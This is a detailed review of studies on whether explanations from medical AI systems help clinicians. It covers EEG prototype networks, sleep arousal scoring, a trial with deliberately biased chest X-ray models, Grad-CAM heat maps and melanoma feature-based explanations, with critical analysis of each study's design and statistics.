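The researchers publish a screenshot of the full system for a recording that the network classified as lateralized periodic discharges. The three prototypes displayed had similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 and affinities of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Multiplying each similarity by its affinity gives the amounts they added to the total for that class, which were 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417. A doctor can look at the three recordings, decide that one is a poor match, and see how much of the total depended on it.

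Barnett and colleagues say that these explanations have perfect fidelity, since the network computes its answer from the same similarities and affinities that it displays. That is true of steps 2 to 4, but nobody can read how the network produces the 1,275 numbers in step 1. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician has to guess how much the height or spacing of the waves affected the similarity. The system also plots each recording on a two-dimensional map. Reducing 1,275 dimensions to two distorts some distances, so two recordings that look close on the map may not be close in the calculation.

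Prototypes for pairs of classes can help doctors decide on treatment. Periodic discharges at 2 hertz are more dangerous than those at 1 hertz, and faster ones tend to match a prototype that falls between periodic discharges and seizures. A doctor who sees that match has a reason to consider stronger treatment, which the class label alone would not give.

The interpretable network was at least as accurate as SPaRCNet, the black-box network from which it took its starting weights. Its average AUC was 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, and for seizures the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.86. The published P values overstate the evidence that it is better. Recordings from the same patient resemble one another, so it is fairer to draw random samples of patients than of recordings, and the interpretable network had the higher average AUC in only 77% of the patient samples. It also used 50 seconds of each recording,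 whereas SPaRCNet was designed for 10, and the extra context may explain part of the gain. At a second hospital, Brigham and Women's, the interpretable network's average AUC was 0.85.

### Did the examples help the readers?

To test whether the network helps people read EEGs, the researchers invited 13 clinical staff, eight of whom finished. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors with backgrounds in neurology, stroke and dermatology, but no EEG experts. After some basic training, each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart and in a different order. The researchers randomly assigned each person to have AI help in either the first round or the second. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

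With AI help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. All eight readers improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The smallest gain is less certain than the rest, since its P value was 0.043 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 on a two-sided test. Recognition of seizures rose from 45% to 65%, so even with help the readers mislabeled about a third of seizures. They also took longer with AI help, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

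Practice does not explain the improvement. The five readers who began without AI scored 27 points higher with it on average, and the three who began with AI scored 20 points higher with it. Improvement from practice would inflate the first group's gain and reduce the second group's, but the average of the two gains is still 23.5 points.

However, the recordings were easier to classify than those on a real ward. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed and included each class equally often. At Brigham and Women's, 60% of recordings belonged to the "other" class. A tool that helps people tell apart six equally common patterns may help less when most recordings show none of the five harmful ones.

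The study also can't show that interpretability produced the gain. In the AI rounds, the screen showed the new recording, one similar prototype with its class, and a bar chart of the network's six probabilities. A reader could compare the two recordings or just pick the class with the tallest bar. Either approach would raise accuracy and make readers agree with each other more often, as they did (62% of the time, up from 47%). No group saw the bar chart without the prototype or used a black-box tool.

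Some details suggest that the AI's answer mattered a good deal. One reader praised the probabilities in a written comment, and another said that the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. If readers had learned from the examples, those who began with AI should have done better afterwards without it. They scored 49% unaided, compared with 46% for readers who had not yet seen the AI, but this difference means little because one group had three people and the other had five. Still, all seven readers who answered a survey felt that the round with AI had improved their own ability to identify the patterns.

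Duke University's press release, Kingery's *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (2024), adds that the readers did better than people who used a similar black-box algorithm in an earlier study. It gives no figures and doesn't identify that study. Even with those details, different readers and recordings would make the comparison weak. A better design would give some readers only the bar chart and others both the chart and the example. Testing the example alone would be harder, because a labeled prototype reveals the network's answer.

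Barnett and colleagues also do not report readers' accuracy separately for the recordings the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. If the network were right on 80 of the 100 recordings, a reader who copied every answer would score 80%, about as high as the three best readers in the study (79%, 80% and 82%), but would catch none of its mistakes.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that the tool could stand in for a neurologist when none is available, or help staff decide when to call one. The reader study used old recordings, so it did not test either use on patients. A team with many of the same members has since extended the approach to the brief discharges between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy (*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026).

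### Opaque and explained help for sleep scorers

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), a study of sleep recordings, includes the black-box comparison that the EEG reader study lacked. Eight professional scorers, each with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, looked for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep that show up on an EEG. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

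A neural network suggested where arousals began. In the black-box conditions, scorers saw only its suggestions. In the conditions the researchers call white-box, scorers also saw the network's confidence, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and markings on the parts of each signal that had supposedly influenced it. The network was equally opaque in both, so the study tests post-hoc explanations, not an interpretable model.

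One of those explanations, a bar chart, ranked the signals by their overall influence on the network. The top three were abdominal breathing movement, pulse and chest breathing movement, but the official scoring rules require every arousal to be visible in the EEG. The network may have relied on changes in breathing and pulse that accompany arousals. However, the method behind the chart measures influence by comparison with random noise, and Kraft and colleagues warn that this can produce misleading results for some signals. A scorer who found the chart odd could not tell whether the problem was in the network or the chart.

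The researchers also varied whether scorers had the suggestions from the start or only when reviewing a recording they had already scored by hand. Each scorer worked through all four combinations in random order, with about three hours of recorded sleep in each. When the suggestions came at the review stage, the researchers could see exactly which marks scorers changed after seeing them.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a scorer's marks that are correct) and recall (the share of true arousals that the scorer marks):

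F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the two recordings that people first scored by hand, the researchers used two answer keys. One was a consensus of the unaided scorers and the hospital's original scoring. The other was the original scoring alone, which came from the same source as the network's training data.

| | F1 against the consensus | F1 against the original scoring |
|---|---|---|
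| Scorers alone | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers with AI | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AI alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

AI help clearly improved the scorers' performance against the original scoring, but not against the consensus, where lower precision offset the gain in recall. After seeing the suggestions, the average scorer added about 13 marks that were correct according to the consensus and 34 that were incorrect. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the network's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. One scorer accepted so many that they ended up with 75 of the 76 true arousals and 236 false ones.

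The gain in the right-hand column may therefore mean only that the network led people to score more like the hospital staff who had labelled its training data. The consensus is also an imperfect standard, because the scorers agreed barely more than expected by chance. Their unaided marks also helped to form the consensus, which gives unaided scoring an advantage.

In the main result, explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used them as a later check. This figure compares two ratios, not accuracy. Each ratio is the F1 score of the scorers with AI divided by the F1 score of the AI alone, both measured against the original scoring.

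| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Later check, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Later check, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

In the later check, the scorers' F1 was 13% higher with explanations (0.59) than without (0.52). The rest of the 30% arises because the AI did worse on the recording that came with explanations, which raises the ratio. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without, although the ratio was higher.

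All eight scorers worked on the same patient's recording within each condition, so the effect of the explanations is mixed up with differences between the four patients. The researchers used the ratio to adjust for this, but it corrects only for how hard a recording was for the AI, which may differ from how hard it was for people. Rotating the recordings among the conditions would have separated the effect of the explanations from the patient differences without adding scorers.

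Timing had a clearer effect on the total number of arousals, which doctors use for diagnosis. Scorers with AI tended to count too few arousals compared with the original key, and the later check reduced this shortfall by about 24 percentage points on average. The median count was 14% too low in the later check with explanations and 43% too low with black-box help from the start. Seeing the suggestions from the start may have discouraged scorers from searching for arousals themselves. When black-box help was available from the start, the scorer who accepted so many suggestions looked only at the places the AI had marked.

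However, a total closer to the original count does not necessarily mean that people read the recordings more accurately. In the later check, they added many marks and deleted hardly any, so their totals rose towards that count whether or not the new marks were in the right places. The improvement over the same people's unaided counts was small enough to be due to chance.

Both the explanations and the later check made scoring slower. Most scorers preferred to have help from the start, although that timing gave less accurate counts. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

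## Heat maps and a biased chest X-ray model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately built faulty models and showed clinicians heat maps that revealed the fault. This removed the doubt faced by a sleep scorer who found an explanation odd but could not tell whether the network or the explanation was at fault. The experiment was published in JAMA in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

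### A model that read age from the bones

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They worked through clinical vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways).

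Each clinician saw nine vignettes. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Of the six AI vignettes, three used a standard model and three a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes some of the biases. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. Another always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. A third always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other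 two diagnoses came from the standard model.

The researchers made the pneumonia model by training a network to predict age and presenting its output as a prediction of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted signs of age such as bone density. In one published example, the colour lies over the bones and outside the lungs. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a clinician who understood the map had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

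Without AI, 73.0% of clinicians' assessments were correct (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps did little to reduce the loss. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits the study's design, since each biased model reported a disease whether or not the patient had it.

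With the biased models, the heat maps themselves brought an estimated improvement of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial rules out full recovery, which would have needed 11.3 points, but not partial recovery, because the upper end of the interval would undo nearly two thirds of the harm. The researchers had expected partial recovery, according to the hypothesis registered in Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*.

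Random assignment makes the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps reliable. The comparisons with the baseline are a little weaker because the vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected answers to the later ones. But neither would easily explain why the same clinicians did better than at baseline with one model and much worse with the other.

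Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the flaw to be obvious and expected participants to notice it. In the University of Michigan's account, she explains that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never used a heat map may take the colour as a sign that the software has examined the image carefully. The participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and imaging specialists might have read the maps better. They answered a web survey and were younger than average, with a median age of 34, so the size of the effect could be different on a ward.

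### How a gradient heat map is computed

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is among the most widely used heat-map methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image in one layer after another. The last of these layers holds many coarse grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a pneumonia score y, the method does the following:

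1. It runs the X-ray through the network and keeps the channels. A(k, i, j) is the number in row i and column j of channel k.
2. For each of these numbers it calculates the gradient ∂y/∂A(k, i, j), which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each channel. The average, w(k), is the channel's weight.
4. For each position it multiplies every channel by its weight, adds up the products, and replaces negative totals with zero:

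heat(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of w(k) × A(k, i, j))

5. It stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

An invented network has two channels and four positions. The first channel has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of −0.2.

| Part of X-ray | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
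| Lower left | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower left comes out brightest. If channel 1 detects the hazy white patches that pneumonia causes, the score has a sound basis. If it instead detects a plastic tube lying across the same part of the chest, the same numbers in the grid produce an identical heat map, because step 4 adds the channels together and discards the information about which pattern each one detected. A heat map therefore cannot show what a network inferred from the region it highlights. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, makes the same distinction between the part of an image a model used and the reason for its decision.

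The calculation loses other information too. The network found evidence against pneumonia in the upper left and nothing in the lower right, but both appear blank. The grid is also coarse, commonly 7 by 7, so each square covers an area roughly five centimetres wide on a full chest X-ray. A collarbone, the top of a lung and a hospital's printed label can all fall into one or two squares.

### Testing the maps

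A localization test checks whether a heat map's colour falls where experts see disease, while a faithfulness test checks whether the map depends on what the network uses. A map can pass one test and fail the other. The age model's maps, for example, missed the disease but correctly showed that the network relied on bone.

Adebayo and colleagues ran an early faithfulness test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checked whether the heat maps changed. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but some other popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before because they were largely tracing edges in the image.

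Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight heat-map methods on medical images for localization, dependence on the model's weights, and consistency between retrained networks, and every method failed at least one test. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located disease best of the seven, but all of them did worse than the human benchmark.

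Highlighting the right features does not prove that a heat map shows how the network made its decision. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the brightness of Grad-CAM maps correlated well with features that experts had marked by hand (r between 0.66 and 0.89). In 86.7% of the expert evaluations, the reviewer reported more trust after seeing the explanation. The researchers nevertheless warn that agreement with experts is not such proof. The maps also performed poorly on staining artefacts, overlapping cells and unusual immature cells, where reviewers most need help.

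A more direct approach is to change the image and see how the network's output changes. *Mask of Truth* covers the medically relevant part of each image. Networks trained on one large collection of chest X-rays still performed better than chance with the lungs hidden, so they were using information from outside the lungs. Nobody has to interpret a colour overlay in this test, but it shows how a model behaves over many images, while a doctor with a patient has only one.

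### The "false hope" argument

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam drew a general conclusion from such weaknesses. They disputed the idea that an explanation lets a clinician decide whether to trust the prediction for a particular patient.

Like Rudin, they object that an explanation only approximates a complex model and that users cannot tell when the explanation is wrong. Even an accurate heat map leaves what they call an interpretability gap. Colour over the lower lung might mean that the network detected an infection, or that it responded to the outline of the heart or to a texture produced by the X-ray machine. The viewer has to guess which, and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. A heat map that highlights the expected area can therefore make a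 doctor more confident in a prediction based on an irrelevant feature.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals and regulators should seek assurance from thorough internal and external validation rather than require an explanation for each patient. They still consider explanations useful to developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour across many cases.

The JAMA trial supports them and goes further. They worried mainly that a heat map highlighting a plausible area would reassure clinicians. Jabbour's participants saw maps that highlighted implausible areas and still mostly failed to recover from the biased model's errors.

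Defenders of explanations can point to faults that people found with them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used a very large number of variables without prior selection. A closer look revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. If visiting habits changed, the predictions could go wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other methods to examine networks that detected the disease on X-rays. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that the networks relied on side markers, annotations and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues recommended applying explanation methods to every medical AI application before routine use.

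These examples support giving explanations to reviewers, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues already accept. Like the team that found the asthma rule, the people who found these faults were studying a model rather than making a decision about one patient.

A stronger reply is that heat maps are poor explanations and better ones could still help at the bedside. The dental review favours software that outlines the bone, marks where the enamel meets the root and measures the distance between them. A dentist would measure the same distance and can correct a misplaced line. However, the review reports that none of its included studies tested whether such output made clinicians more accurate. For checks before deployment, Jabbour's *About Me (CV)* lists a newer method called DEPICT. It uses an image generator to shuffle a named concept among the images, then ranks concepts by how much the classifier's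 performance drops.

Both proposals address the complaint that a heat map doesn't show what the model found. No trial has yet shown clinicians using the better explanation from either proposal to reject wrong advice.

### When marks on the image helped

Ghassemi also worked on an experiment in which marks on X-rays did improve diagnosis. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians eight patient cases, each with a chest X-ray and written diagnostic advice. Some advice came with a mark showing where the proposed condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. They excluded two cases from the analysis because neither had a mark.

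Accuracy among doctors in internal and emergency medicine was 5.66% higher with marks (P = 0.042). Among radiologists it was 3.41% higher, which could be due to chance (P = 0.120). In the combined analysis, marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 (interval 1.37 to 3.85). One result below the usual threshold and another above it do not establish that the benefit differed between the groups, although the title credits it to non-specialists. The published model had no term to test that difference. On the hardest case, marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably as well.

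The marks pointed to a finding in the patient that a physician could look at and recognise. A heat map instead describes the network, so its viewer has to work out what that means for the patient. All the advice in the experiment was also correct, so a doctor who copied it without looking would have scored 100%. The experiment could therefore detect under-reliance but not over-reliance.

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They compared local explanations, which marked the relevant part of the patient's image, with global ones, which showed an example from another patient with the same condition. When the AI was right, local explanations were clearly better: physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with them and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians were correct only about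 a quarter of the time with either kind, and local explanations were perhaps slightly worse (23.6% against 26.1%). Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when the explanation was local, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Explanations based on example images have had mixed results elsewhere. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

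The most favourable recent result concerns bleeding inside the skull. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants read 50 head CT scans in each of three sessions: one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and marks on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

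Compared with no AI, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). This figure combines the benefit of the prediction with that of the marks. According to the preprint's abstract, however, the marks themselves reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on harder scans with a bleed. Readers also rated marked advice as more useful than plain advice. They were about two seconds faster per scan than when reading alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

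Novak and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial head CT tool that highlights the abnormalities it finds. When 30 readers used it on 150 scans, their sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans they caught, rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. At these rates, the tool would reduce the total number of correct readings wherever fewer than about 45% of scans are abnormal. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since a missed bleed can kill and a false alarm usually leads to a second look. Readers received the tool's findings and its marks together, so the trade-off cannot be attributed to the marks.

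Heat maps have added less when experiments measured their effect separately from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, found that 72.5% of its studies used heat maps or similar overlays, and that clinicians generally liked them. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons were correct 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. When an explanation led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a skin disease study in which clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

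### How the share of wrong advice shapes the result

The brain-scan study concludes that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance, while the JAMA trial mostly warns about over-reliance. They disagree partly because the AI's error rate differed between the two experiments.

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, a clinician's final answer is wrong only if they reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Suppose clinicians reject correct advice 10% of the time and accept wrong advice 30% of the time. The table applies these made-up rates to 100 scans.

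| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors against right advice | Errors with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 |

The clinicians behave identically in every row. Under-reliance causes more errors until a quarter of the advice is wrong, and after that over-reliance causes more. In the brain-scan study, 20% of the advice was wrong. At that rate, under-reliance causes more errors in this example, even though a reader is three times as likely to err when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Total harm therefore depends on the accuracy of the particular tool, so it is a poor measure of how well people can tell good advice from bad.

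*Calibrating Reliance* also found under-reliance on AI outside brain scans. It tested more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. AI advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to use it was a more common and more consequential problem than misusing it. The professionals gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them slower to change their minds and so more likely to reject both wrong and right advice.

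The JAMA trial lets readers work out the effect of a different mixture, because it reports the standard and biased models separately. If a share b of cases comes with a biased prediction, the average change in accuracy from using AI without heat maps is

(1 − b) × 2.9 − b × 11.3

This is zero when b is about 20%. With heat maps, using the figures of 4.4 and 9.1, the break-even point is about 33%. Both percentages are rough because the intervals are wide. Half of the AI vignettes in the trial used a biased model, which gives an average loss of 4.2 points without heat maps and 2.4 with them. If the researchers had used only the standard model, they would have reported a gain from AI and a slightly larger gain with heat maps, much like the chest X-ray experiment in which all the advice was correct.

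An average over a realistic mix of cases can also mislead, because a biased model concentrates its mistakes on one group. Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients are 80 or older, and the pneumonia model described above misleads clinicians only about them. Without heat maps, accuracy would rise by about 0.8 points across the hospital but fall by 11.3 points among patients 80 or older. A hospital that monitored only the overall figure would keep the model, and the trial gives little reason to expect that clinicians shown its heat maps would object.

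## Explained melanoma diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms

The viewer of a heat map has to guess what the network found in the coloured area. A research programme led from the German Cancer Research Center has tried to solve this problem for melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. An early melanoma can look much like a nevus, or mole. Dermatologists tell the two apart by examining the skin under magnification (dermoscopy) for features such as thick, branched lines or black dots near the edge of the lesion. The programme's AI system gives a diagnosis, lists the features it detected and outlines them on the image.

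### Teaching a network the features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) compiled ten features that suggest melanoma and eight that suggest a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 images of lesions whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy. They already knew each diagnosis, and they chose and outlined the features that justified it. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion, and the researchers counted a feature as present if any of them chose it.

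The system uses a convolutional network that learned to output a score for each feature, whereas most image classifiers learn to output a diagnosis. It then applies a fixed rule that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. Doctors use a similar rule in a seven-point checklist for melanoma.

During training, the program adjusted the network to make this total as small as possible:

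loss = feature loss + 10 × region loss

The feature loss is large when the network misses features that the dermatologists chose or reports ones that they did not. The region loss compares the dermatologists' outline of a feature with the network's Grad-CAM heat map for it:

Dice score = 2 × shared area / (area of heat map + area of outline)

region loss = 1 − average Dice score

If the outline covers 10 squares of a grid and the heat map covers 8, with 6 in common, the Dice score is 12/18, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.33. Reducing this loss therefore trained the network to identify the correct features and locate them accurately.

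Anyone can check whether the listed features add up to the diagnosis, but not how the system gets from pixels to features. The first step of the prototype network for EEGs is hidden in the same way. The system draws a polygon around the most influential area and states whether the evidence for the feature is strong. It uses outlines because two dermatologists who advised on the display rejected coloured heat maps, in which the colour hid the lesion. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, so they are post-hoc explanations.

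Learning the features did not reduce accuracy. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, against 80% for the same type of network trained only on diagnoses. Its heat maps also concentrated more on the lesion and less on the surrounding skin, where rulers and surgical pen marks can cause errors. Average heat was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. This comparison favors the system, because its training directly rewarded heat maps that matched outlines on the lesion. In a separate test, the researchers scrambled the highlighted pixels, measured how much the output changed, and concluded that the explanations were faithful.

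### More trust without more accuracy

In the reader study, 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists, each diagnosed 14 lesions three times. Half the lesions were melanomas. The clinicians had no help in the first phase, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. The phases were at least two weeks apart, and nobody told the clinicians that the lesions were the same each time.

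Clinicians' mean balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with plain AI. With explanations it was 73.2%, but this further difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Even so, the explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% on average and their trust in the AI by 18%.

Chanda and colleagues also report how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overall and when it was wrong. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, those figures imply roughly the following.

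| | Plain AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 80% | 82% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 37% | 32% |

The drop in the second row could be due to chance (P = 0.126), but there is no sign in the study that a list of checkable features helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. Telling them how strong the evidence was didn't make them more discerning either. Their average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none.

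Part of the trouble may be that dermatologists often apply the same terms differently. In the first phase, clinicians chose features to justify their own diagnoses, and the overlap between two clinicians' choices for the same lesion had an average Dice score of only 0.28. The score between clinicians and the AI was 0.27. A clinician who disputes a listed feature therefore can't easily tell whether the AI has made an error or has chosen a feature that another clinician might also choose.

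The annotators' habits also carried over into the explanations. For nevi, the system's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", a nevus that resembles a melanoma, because one annotator had chosen it for most nevi. Many participants disagreed with this label, and it gives a doctor little to check. When clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more if it had chosen features similar to theirs (r = 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative.

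Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from the explanations, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.2). Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with AI that gave no explanations, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. This fits the idea that clinicians have to know the features well to check them.

### A small gain in the second study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 76 dermatologists and recorded their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with plain AI and at least two weeks later with explanations. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Over 16 lesions, the mean gain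 is slightly less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

The two studies disagree less than their P values suggest. Among participants whose accuracy changed when they saw explanations, 63% improved in the 2025 study and 60% in the 2024 study. A rough calculation from the published P values indicates that the difference between the average gains, 2.8 and 0.9 points, could be due to chance.

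Chanda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference, if it is real, but they didn't test any of them separately. The 2025 participants only had to diagnose, whereas those in 2024 also rated their confidence and trust. The 2025 system showed only its most confident explanation instead of every feature it had detected, so participants had less to read and the explanation was more likely to be right. The AI was also more accurate, at 86.5%. Greater accuracy should help in both phases, so it would explain a larger gain from explanations only if the explanations had improved as well.

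To make the AI more accurate, the researchers had given the network a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without annotations. The diagnosis therefore no longer had to follow from the listed features, as it had under the rule of two, so the explanations in the more successful study may have been less faithful than those in the earlier one.

The order of the phases is a more serious problem. In both studies, clinicians always assessed the same lesions with plain AI before explained AI. The 2025 paper cites research showing that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but that research was on radiology. People can also get better at the task, or at using the AI, without remembering the lesions.

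Practice could even account for the difference between the studies. Clinicians in the 2024 study saw explanations on their third pass through the lesions, when they may already have gained most of the benefit of practice, while those in the 2025 study saw them on their second. Dozens of the clinicians credited in the 2025 paper are also credited in the 2024 paper, so many participants may have used similar explanations before. Showing half the participants the explanations first would have separated the effect of explanations from that of practice.

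### Eye movements

Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 took part through their own webcams and 25 wore a more precise tracking device. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the webcam group (P = 0.018) and by 2.3 points in the smaller group that wore the device (P = 0.31).

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations, or brief pauses of the gaze on one spot, when they disagreed with the AI.

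| | Agreed with AI | Disagreed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| AI with explanations | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

Chanda and colleagues interpret the additional fixations as a sign of greater mental effort, with dermatologists re-examining the lesion when they doubt the AI. Looking longer could also have led them to disagree. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations didn't differ significantly with and without explanations, so there is no evidence that explanations led dermatologists to look more closely at its mistakes.

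In the device group, more experienced dermatologists needed fewer fixations (r = −0.78 with plain AI and −0.61 with explanations), but the webcam group showed no significant correlation. With plain AI, lesions on which dermatologists disagreed drew slightly more fixations (r = 0.14). With explanations, this correlation disappeared when the researchers pooled the two groups, but it was 0.13 in each group separately. Pooling may have hidden it because the two trackers record very different numbers of fixations.

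The totals don't separate looks at the lesion from looks at the explanation, and a fixation can't show why someone looked. All the lesions in the study had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, whereas in ordinary practice most are clearly benign and the dermatologist also knows the patient's history.

### Explained AI compared with what?

The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* seems more favorable to explanations. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. Trust increased in 24 of 33 studies. Neither melanoma study is among the 51 that the review covers.

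However, the reviewers accepted either AI without explanations or no AI as the baseline for diagnostic accuracy. The melanoma results show how much this choice matters. The table also includes that review's neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours.

| | No AI | Plain AI | Explained AI | Gain over no AI | Gain over plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 7.0 | 0.9 |
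| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 6.0 | 0.8 |
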